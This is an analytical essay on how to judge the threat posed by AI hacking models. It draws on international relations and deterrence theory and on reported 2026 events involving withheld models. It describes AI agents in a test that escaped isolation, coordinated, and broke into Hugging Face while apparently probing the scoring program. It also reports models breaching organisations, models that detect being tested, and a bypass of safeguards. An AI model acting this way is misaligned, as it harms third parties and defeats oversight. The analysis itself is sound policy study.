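Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states form alliances against the most threatening power, which need not be the strongest. He used this to explain why most of Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States during the Cold War, when judging threats by power alone should have led them to side with the weaker Soviet Union. He listed four things that make a state threatening: its total resources, its nearness, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear to be.

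Walt argued that total power alone does not determine how threatening a state is, but three of his four factors (total power, nearness and ability to attack) are still partly about capability. The fourth is apparent intentions. His list applies to AI with some adjustment. Nearness matters much less for a hacking model than for an army, because the model can reach a power company on another continent as easily as one across the street. Ability to attack is hard to separate from ability to defend when the same model finds flaws for both purposes. These two factors therefore do less to distinguish a threatening AI developer from a harmless one, and the assessment has to rely more on apparent intentions.

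In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), Alexander Wendt observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, the example used in the calculation above. He argued that this is because the British are friends of the United States and the North Koreans are not, and that what weapons mean to a state depends on such shared understandings. Mearsheimer could accept the observation and still reply that friendships between states have ended before, sometimes within a few years. On that view, Washington is right to be calm about the British arsenal this year but should not promise to be calm about it in 2050.

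In *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (2007), Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero tested both ideas in three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. Participants saw more threat when their own side was militarily weak, as Mearsheimer's school would expect, and less when they shared an identity with the other side, as Wendt's would. In two of the three experiments, the effect of power also depended on identity. This partly supports Singer's multiplication, which implies that extra weapons should worry people more when they already expect hostility.

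Later survey experiments in China and the United States call the finding about power into question. People assigned to lead a powerful country saw a neighbour acquiring nuclear weapons as more threatening than people assigned to lead a weak country did. One possible reason is that power makes people rely more on their gut feelings, including their suspicions. All of these experiments measure perceived threat, so they can't show how dangerous the other side really is, but they make it unlikely that people judge threat by the number of weapons alone.

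A US intelligence review from 1976 also shows the risk of assuming the worst. That year George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outside experts use the agency's secret files on Soviet nuclear forces to write a rival assessment. The panel, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. Anne Hessing Cahn, who later studied the declassified report, found that Team B had expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect American submarines other than by sound, but still suggested that it might have deployed one.

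Team B started from a pessimistic view of Soviet intent and used it to fill gaps in the evidence about capability. People often cite the panel as an example of what goes wrong when analysts judge by capability, but it complained that the CIA paid too much attention to hardware and too little to what Soviet leaders wanted. An analyst could just as easily make the reverse mistake, exaggerating a weapon and then inferring a motive from it. Defenders of the panel reply that the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile deployments some years before, so it was reasonable to challenge the agency's methods even if many of the panel's answers were wrong.

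Worst-case thinking also costs money. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* puts the increase in American domestic security spending in the decade after the September 2001 attacks at more than a trillion dollars, and judges it excessive. It argues that officials focused on the worst that terrorists might do and neglected how likely it was. Judging AI developers only by their most dangerous model would be the same error.

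### How governments read intent

If intent matters, governments need a way to estimate it. Yarhi-Milo studied how they did so in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

She compared three explanations of how observers infer intent. They might infer it from military capabilities, or from costly behaviour such as invading a neighbour or signing a binding treaty. Her own explanation was that leaders attend to whatever is vivid or fits their expectations, while intelligence services attend to what they are experts in. The records fitted her explanation best.

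Leaders relied heavily on their prior beliefs, even when they had evidence that should have been hard to dismiss. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter changed his view of Soviet intentions drastically, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, believed for the rest of his time in office that Moscow was merely opportunistic. A few years later, Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, remained convinced until he left office that the Soviet Union was expansionist, even though Mikhail Gorbachev had made several major concessions.

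Leaders also trusted their impressions of people. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues based their conclusions about Germany partly on Hitler's private assurances and his manner in meetings. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet aims had changed. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of intelligence, recalled that he had never met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and felt he had to allow that a president who had met Brezhnev might understand him better.

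Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. The British chiefs of staff repeatedly used the pace of German rearmament to estimate when Germany would go to war. In April 1938 they judged that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. Their estimate was too reassuring, even though judging by capability is supposed to be the cautious method, because they assumed that Hitler would wait until his army was as ready as they thought it needed to be. American estimates of Soviet intentions were flawed in a different way. Analysts predicted future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet aims, then used the predicted forces as evidence of those aims.

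Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, and all three of her cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. Still, her findings suggest how outsiders may judge an AI company that keeps a dangerous model to itself. An official who has met the chief executive may give too much weight to how sincere he seemed, while an intelligence agency may rely on counts of data centres because it knows how to make them. Neither kind of evidence is much help in predicting what the company would do with the model under pressure.

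### Thresholds set by capability

AI developers largely leave intent out when they decide how to protect their own models. They publish safety frameworks that set out in advance which abilities will trigger extra precautions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open up unprecedented new ones. For example, a model can reach Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

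In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking capability as a precaution. In August, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at the higher level, Critical. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, as it explained in the post *Path to Astra*. It began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the model's full abilities.

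None of this required OpenAI to believe that anyone planned an attack. The capability-first rule suits a developer because it can test a model before anyone else gets it, but can't examine the intentions of what may be hundreds of millions of users, or of someone who might later steal the model. Safeguards are considered only at the next step.

A low standard of proof, such as being unable to "rule out" a dangerous ability, is easier to defend in a company's safety policy than in a foreign ministry, because a false alarm harms different parties. A developer that wrongly assumes the worst about its own model loses some of its own time and revenue, while a government that makes the same mistake about a rival may start an arms race or attack a country that was no danger to it. The company's policy is different in this respect from Team B's reasoning about Soviet submarine detection, though the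 two may sound alike.

The frameworks also leave out what matters most to a foreign ministry, which is what OpenAI might do with Astra or what the American government might ask it to do. They mainly cover what customers, thieves or the model itself might do. When Beijing learns that Astra is Critical, it gets information about capability from the company that knows most about it, but no information about the intent of that company or its government. The label may well make the holder seem more threatening, but Beijing can't determine from it whether the holder is a threat.

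### Why propensity is a third term

Singer could assume that a weapon does nothing until somebody decides to use it, but an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, may take a harmful step that nobody asked for. Agents that OpenAI was testing did so in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. A threat assessment therefore has to consider a system's propensity for such actions separately from its owner's intent.

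It should enter as an addition to intent. If propensity were simply a third number to multiply, a well-meaning owner with an intent of zero would bring the whole product to zero, however badly the system behaved. The harm can come by either route, so a better version is:

threat ≈ capability × chance that the holder chooses harm or the system causes it unprompted

Suppose a company has a 0.1% chance of deciding to attack someone this year. Its AI system also has a one-in-a-million chance, on each job, of doing serious harm that nobody asked for, and the company gives it 50,000 jobs. If the jobs are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is about 4.9%, and including the chance of a deliberate attack raises the total only to about 5.0%. With a million jobs, the chance of unrequested harm alone would be about 63%. In practice the jobs would not be independent, because every copy of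 the model has the same weaknesses and one unusual situation could trigger failures in many copies at once. Harm might then be rarer but larger.

A nuclear arsenal has no equivalent to the number of jobs an AI model runs. A company can keep a model from the public and still run it all day on its own research, and each job is another chance for something to go wrong. Refraining from attacks keeps the owner's intent low but does not reduce this exposure. Good controls reduce it by stopping a harmful step before it reaches anyone. The Federation of American Scientists notes that if oversight of a powerful system fails, a weakness in the defences can become a threat, which blurs the agencies' line between threat and vulnerability.

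Someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology might object that all this describes a hazard, like a car with bad brakes, and that "threat" should be kept for people who mean harm. The objection is partly about words, since the definition used here counts a source of danger as a threat whether or not anyone means harm. But it also raises the practical question of whether an analyst can estimate propensity the way an engineer estimates how often brakes fail.

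Brown and Cox's distinction between attackers and earthquakes applies to AI testing. Engineers can rely on failure rates because a brake behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. The Federation report that some models detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a less reliable guide to their behaviour in use. They add that several systems can produce dangerous results together even if each behaves as intended alone, so testing one model may miss the problem. A developer that reports one harmful act in a million test jobs therefore gives outsiders much weaker evidence than a brake manufacturer that reports the same rate, even if both figures are accurate.

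## AI models held back in 2026: leaks, unauthorised actions and government reactions

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each built an AI model with dangerous hacking skills and kept some or all of its abilities from the general public. There is no public evidence that any of the companies decided to attack anyone. But outsiders gained access to one of the models on the day it was announced, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and the American government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. These events give some idea of what can go wrong even when those who have a dangerous capability mean no harm.

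### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it expected similar skills to spread soon, possibly to people who would be less careful with them. It wanted defenders to repair important software first, so it gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in free usage. It planned to offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

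By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found over ten thousand software flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, more than they could quickly verify, disclose and patch. An attacker can exploit each flaw until somebody fixes it. A list of flaws is also much easier to copy than a model, and using it doesn't require a data centre. If a partner's list leaked, keeping the model private would not prevent attacks that used those flaws.

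Anthropic announced on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote that it did not yet have the safeguards needed for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

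A week after its statement of 2 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so it may have solved the problem faster than expected. But a foreign government that read the statement would probably have planned for a longer wait.

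### The users nobody had approved

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and used it regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when the story broke. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

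The forum group is an example of people who had a dangerous capability and apparently didn't use it to attack. Anthropic was lucky that they were curious rather than malicious, because it hadn't vetted them. It was also lucky that they had access to a hosted model and not a copy of the weights, because it could still cut them off.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during the year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 20 people it would be about 2%, but 20 people would be too few to repair the world's software. Sharing the model made it more useful to defenders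 but also made a leak more likely.

Lindner also concluded that if a random forum could get in, China already had. This is a guess, because a group that includes a contractor has an advantage a foreign intelligence service may lack, although a good service would try to recruit a contractor too.

### Whether the alarm was marketing

In mid-April, a few days before the leak became public, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Most policymakers had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, but The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that concern about Mythos dominated the talks. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said regulators would have to assess the danger to the financial system quickly.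 Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that the Reserve Bank of Australia was also working with other agencies on what the model meant for the country's banks.

Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, compared Mythos with the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, he said everyone knows where the strait is and how large it is, but Mythos was "an unknown, unknown".

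A danger that nobody can measure is easy to exaggerate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the model, since partners would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) sent to it and $125 per million it produced once their free credits ran out. Finance ministers' concern about the model also gave it free publicity. But Altman was a competitor, and OpenAI was preparing its own restricted hacking model.

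The best evidence that the model's skill was real comes from the people who had to fix the flaws. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video-encoding program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. FFmpeg's maintainers fixed it too. Mozilla's figure doesn't show how many of the 271 vulnerabilities a criminal could have exploited, or how many a cheaper tool would have found, but Mozilla is unlikely to have patched that many flaws in its own browser just to help Anthropic's marketing.

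Evidence also comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell. In April, it found that a model could sometimes complete all 32 steps of its simulated network attack. Willison, a software developer outside the group of trusted partners, found the security risks credible and thought that letting defenders go first justified the delay.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger, though it does not establish that finance ministers needed to turn their attention from the Middle East. A fair reading is that the company had a strong product, described it in the most alarming terms the evidence allowed, and benefited from the attention. By June its interests had changed, and it was trying to persuade the American government that one of its models was less dangerous than officials thought.

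### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

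The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

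If those tests are accurate, this is a strong argument against the order. A leak or a failed safeguard adds danger only to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not already get. Anthropic has proposed making this comparison part of a common standard for judging such failures. The standard would also cover how many kinds of attack a technique unlocks, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could discover it.

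But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it wanted its product back. In April it had benefited from persuading people that Mythos Preview was exceptional, but by June it had an interest in showing that Fable 5 had revealed nothing exceptional. Both claims can be true, because Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block the exceptional capabilities. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their judgement is better evidence than Anthropic's own, though Anthropic is the one reporting it.

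The Amazon report also doesn't fully explain the order. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners and already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards made little difference to it. The news site Semafor reported another motive, the fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. According to an article copied on TechYes, the White House had not confirmed Semafor's claim, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had mentioned only the safeguards. Fear of Chinese access would help explain why the order was about foreigners. Or officials may have included Mythos 5 only because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5.

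The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning about advanced AI on 22 June, while both models were still restricted. Washington's order treated the other four members as foreign and made no distinction between a British bank and a Chinese one.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been without it for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. Anthropic says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new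 models and computing power for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

The US government treated Anthropic's models as a security problem because of what other people might do with them. It had not accused Anthropic of planning to hurt anyone. Customers abroad lost a service because of a decision by a government they had no say in.

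### Harm that the holder never chose

Theft of the weights would probably be the worst kind of leak of a withheld model, because the owner couldn't undo it. No public report establishes that anyone stole the weights of a Mythos model in 2026.

A rival may not need to steal a model's weights to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights. This is why the suspicion of Chinese access mattered even if the weights were safe. A student model that was somewhat worse at hacking could still do a lot of damage, and Anthropic could not switch it off.

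Customers and insiders can misuse a model without breaking in. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, although this policy harms customer relations. It also expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. An employee who works with a version without such safeguards doesn't need a bypass, so the company has to rely on other controls for insiders.

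An AI system can also act by itself. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

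That motive involved no hostility towards Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was still broken into. OpenAI had not chosen to attack it either. On 17 July, OpenAI could have denied any involvement in good faith and been wrong. Asking the holder of a dangerous capability about its intentions is of little use when the holder doesn't know what its systems have recently done.

The number of agents involved also matters because it suggests that they did not act independently. If each of the 1,200 had a 1% chance of joining an attack, regardless of what the others did, about 12 would have joined. Nearly 60 times as many did, presumably because the agents had similar tendencies and could communicate. Because failures can cluster like this, a long period without trouble is less reassuring than it looks.

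On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In September the company disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

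These cases may be weaker evidence of a dangerous propensity than the one at Hugging Face. If testers tell a model to attack a practice target and mistakenly leave a real one within its reach, much of the fault is theirs. A company can also correct a faulty test more easily than train away a propensity. But people who run thousands of tests will make mistakes again, and a more capable model can do more harm when they do.

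A developer has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, but in the July incidents the tests gave the models an opportunity to do harm. Testing less would leave the developer unaware of what its models can do, so it is better to contain the tests properly.

OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). Shelving the release protects customers, but it protects other people only if OpenAI also stops running the model or contains it well.

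### Google holds back Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted its first release to selected cybersecurity partners through a programme called Fairwind. Google vets each organisation in the programme and limits access to approved teams. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds that partners may not resell or share their access. Google was also arranging access for the American government. It planned to release the model later to paying developers and subscribers, but gave no date.

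Google's precautions cover more than leaks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* connects them with the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. It reports that Google would monitor Argon's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, so that it could stop the model if necessary. Vetting partners makes misuse less likely, and monitoring is meant to catch the model acting on its own. Neither precaution limits how Google or the American government could use Argon.

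A few days later, on 6 October, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards blocking their work. Six months after the first announcement, the company had replaced its list of invited partners with something more like a licensing scheme. This lets more defenders get help, but the company also has to vet many more people.

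### Four different fears

People who called these models a security threat feared different things. The table groups these fears by whether a believable promise from the developer never to attack anyone would have eased them.

| Worry | Who expressed it | Would such a promise help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The holder, or its government, may attack | Chinese officials | Partly, but it would not bind the American government |
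| Others may steal or misuse the model | Security specialists and, apparently, the American officials behind the June order | No |
| Others may soon build something similar | Anthropic | No |
| Defenders may be unable to get the model | Observers of non-American banks, and Chinese officials | No |

The finance ministers' reactions are hard to put in a single category. Bailey and Champagne wanted to protect the financial system from attacks, and there is no sign that they expected Anthropic itself to attack it. They would have been about as worried whether an attacker used a leaked copy of Mythos or a rival's model.

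On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Argon both appeared within four months. Google says that Argon can find and patch critical flaws by itself, and its introductory price is less than a tenth of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. These are only two companies, and both restricted their models, but Anthropic seems more likely to have overestimated the wait than underestimated it. If so, holding back a model gives defenders a few months, and the value of the delay depends on how many flaws they repair in that time.

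Some Chinese commentators had the opposite worry, that others would not catch up. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, describes an article by Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, that was pessimistic about the prospects of open developers with less capable models. This worry is about competition, and Anthropic could cause it even if an attack were impossible.

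Being denied access to a model is a security problem in itself if attackers may get a similar one first. An April report on the IMF meetings, carried by Longport, says it was unclear how much Anthropic was sharing with officials and bankers outside the United States. The American head of one European bank had received only a promise of briefings. The report warns that restricted access could leave parts of the financial system unable to follow the IMF's advice on keeping up with cyber threats. A bank in that position has a reasonable complaint against Anthropic even if it fully trusts the company.

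In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials saw Mythos and similar American models as potential offensive weapons, and also questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The story relies on unnamed sources, and OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces part of it. The Next Web describes the officials as resentful about being shut out. The two reactions are consistent, because a country that fears a hacking model has good reason to want to check its own software with it. Anthropic and Washington have a reason to refuse, because American officials suspect Chinese companies of training their models on American ones.

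Beijing could fear an attack without thinking badly of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic had said in April that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials. Jungco's article also links to a report that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos. If that report is right, a promise of restraint from Anthropic would not have covered the agency's use of the model. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, Beijing had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or other American developers but was already preparing countermeasures.

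## How an unused capability deters and coerces

Beijing was preparing countermeasures against American models even though, as far as anyone has shown, nobody had used them to attack China. The models had therefore influenced another government. Nuclear strategists spent decades working out how a weapon can influence other governments without being launched. Much of their reasoning applies to AI, but some of it depends on how destructive nuclear weapons are.

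### The power to hurt

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An army uses brute force to seize a hill, and succeeds if it is stronger than the defenders. A kidnapper uses coercion because he can't take the ransom himself and has to make the family want to hand it over. He would lose his leverage if he killed the hostage, which illustrates Schelling's point that the power to hurt, unlike brute force, "is most successful when held in reserve".

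A lack of damage is therefore poor evidence that violence played no part. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because the Danes had submitted. In 1847 an American army at Mexico City obtained everything the United States wanted from the war without saying what it could do to the capital, because the Mexican government had already seen it shell Vera Cruz. A government might likewise give way in a trade dispute if it learned that a rival's AI could shut down its hospitals, and the rival could truthfully say that it had never launched an attack.

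Besides a weapon, coercion requires a victim who knows what the other side wants and believes that giving it will prevent the harm. Schelling pointed out that the prospect of death can't influence someone who will die whatever he does, because he has no choice to make.

Schelling's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, from compellence, which makes someone act or stop. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through. He only has to stay there, and a crash happens only if another driver causes it. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to approach too fast to stop in time. He also needs a deadline, because without one the other driver has no reason to move today. And he has to make clear how far the car must move and that he won't then demand that it move farther.

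NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes compellence as substantially harder than deterrence and refers readers to a 2017 book on nuclear coercion by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. They used a database of 210 military threats, made between 1918 and 2001, that demanded some change from another state. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats from other states about 32%. These figures are evidence against the idea that owning nuclear weapons lets a state get whatever it demands, but they don't show that the weapons weakened its threats, because nuclear states may have made more ambitious demands.

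An AI capability is therefore more likely to help its holder keep what it has than to win something new. Deterrence is also harder for outsiders to recognise, since a state that is deterring its neighbours may look like one that merely owns a weapon.

### What the other side has to believe

Schelling borrowed an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks freely past the London police with nitroglycerine in his jacket and one hand on the detonator. He explains that having the means to kill is "absolutely nothing in the way of protection", and that he is safe because the police believe he would blow himself up.

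They also have to know about the nitroglycerine, have no way to disarm him before he can set it off, and expect him not to set it off if they leave him alone. An unused capability can deter only if the other side knows of it, thinks its holder might use it, can't destroy it first and expects to be spared if it complies.

It is hard even to know what a rival's AI can do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, notes that a model can often do with a lot of reasoning time what it can't do with a little. A rival that tests a model briefly may therefore underestimate it, and if the developer has withheld the model, the rival can't test it at all.

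Private companies build the leading models, which also complicates rivals' judgments about whether a state would use them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, observes that these companies' interests may differ from those of the governments that would rely on them. To judge whether Washington would retaliate with a company's model, Chinese planners have to guess whether the president would order it and whether the company would help.

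Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research institute RAND, made the classic argument that deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive a surprise attack in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter thought Western journalists greatly overestimated how hard a Soviet surprise attack would be and underestimated how hard it would be to retaliate. When an air force magazine reprinted the article, the magazine's editor wrote that deterrence could rest only on "what we would have left", not on what the United States had.

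The United States had learned this in 1941. It sent its best bombers, a fleet of B-17s, as far forward as possible, to Clark Air Base in the Philippines. According to NuclearPolicy101, it parked them wing tip to wing tip. Japanese aircraft destroyed many of them on the ground on the first day of the war.

A model's weights are easier to protect than a bomber, because the owner can store copies in several places. But the data centres needed to run a large model are much easier to find and hit than those copies. A rival can also disarm a hacking model by repairing its own software.

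Lonergan warns that AI may make threats more believable but make promises to spare an opponent who complies less believable. If a government delegates retaliation to fast, autonomous systems, its opponent may doubt that anyone could call them off. Schelling had noted that an enemy who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to strike, and to do it soon. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company choosing it, so a rival might reasonably doubt a promise that such agents would hold back.

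### Deterrence without a stated threat

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in the early 1980s that large nuclear arsenals deter simply by existing, even if nobody announces what would trigger their use. As long as each side could still strike back after the worst possible attack, uncertainty about what would follow is frightening enough to deter an attack. Bundy called this existential deterrence.

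A simple calculation shows why it works for large arsenals. Suppose an aggressor gains 10 units of whatever it values if the victim does nothing, and loses 1,000 if the victim retaliates. Attacking pays only if the chance of retaliation is below

10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

A leader would have to be almost certain of escaping retaliation before launching a nuclear attack, and nobody can be that certain. But if an attacker would gain 10 units without retaliation and lose only 20 with it, attacking is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of retaliation is below 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. Retaliation that caused blackouts for a few days would be closer to this second case. A state that hopes to deter with a hacking model will therefore have to persuade its rival that it would probably respond, which it can hardly do by owning the model and keeping quiet.

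Crisis Magazine's *Making Deterrence Work*, a 1982 criticism of the American Catholic bishops' position on nuclear weapons, argued that a deterrent force is an intention and a threat by its very existence, and that it deters only when its owners intend to use it if necessary. Leaders who keep missiles but have privately decided never to fire them are bluffing.

This objection conflates what the opponent believes with what the owner intends. Deterrence depends on the opponent's beliefs, so an owner who secretly intended never to fire a missile could deter as well as anyone until the secret came out. In practice, however, a nuclear force needs crews who train to launch and officers who expect to obey. Such a force would be very hard to maintain if nobody intended to fire.

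An AI company doesn't need launch crews. It runs its model on the servers it uses for ordinary business, and the same model repairs software for customers. A foreign government could fear retaliation with that model even if nobody at the company or in its home government had ever planned any. The company may therefore deter people by accident and be seen as a threat without having threatened anyone. This makes the Crisis Magazine objection weaker against AI than against missiles.

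### Intending what it would be wrong to do

The holder may sincerely intend to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked how that intention could be right when retaliating would be wrong. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The nation knows that bluffing would probably fail because of leaks or spies, and that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people.

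Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do something one knows is wrong. Kavka called this the Wrongful Intentions Principle, and it seems to cover conditional intentions too. A man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is about as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes.

Some invented numbers show why Kavka nevertheless thought the nation should form the intention. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people, and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Without the intention, there is a 10% chance of attack, so the expected death toll is 10 million. With it, the chance falls to 0.1%, and the expected toll is 0.1% of 200 million, or 200,000. The intention saves 9.8 million lives on average, even though acting on it would kill 100 million people and save nobody.

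Kavka argued that intentions normally matter only because they lead to actions. A deterrent intention also affects other people directly, and if it works, the person who holds it never has to act on it. So someone can want to have such an intention without wanting to carry it out.

This leads to another paradox. A rational and good person in this position can't form the intention to retaliate, because she sees conclusive reasons against acting on it. Promising herself that she will retaliate won't give her a real intention. To form the intention and protect her country, she would have to become less rational or less good.

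Other philosophers tried to remove the conflict. Anthony Kenny held that forming the intention is wrong, and David Gauthier that carrying it out can be right. David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), agreed with Kavka that the intention could be right and the act wrong, since forming an intention and later retaliating are different things. But he thought the puzzle had nothing to do with actual nuclear policy. After a large attack, a president could never be sure that revenge was the only reason left to retaliate, because he would not know how much of the country was left, which enemy weapons remained unfired, or whether a counterattack might stop the war.

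Lewis concluded that leaders who intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right at the time still have "deterrence galore", because the enemy can't know that angry leaders would stay within those limits. His argument is convincing for an arsenal of thousands of warheads, where even restrained retaliation would be terrible. It is less convincing for a hacking model, because a restrained attack with one might not frighten anybody.

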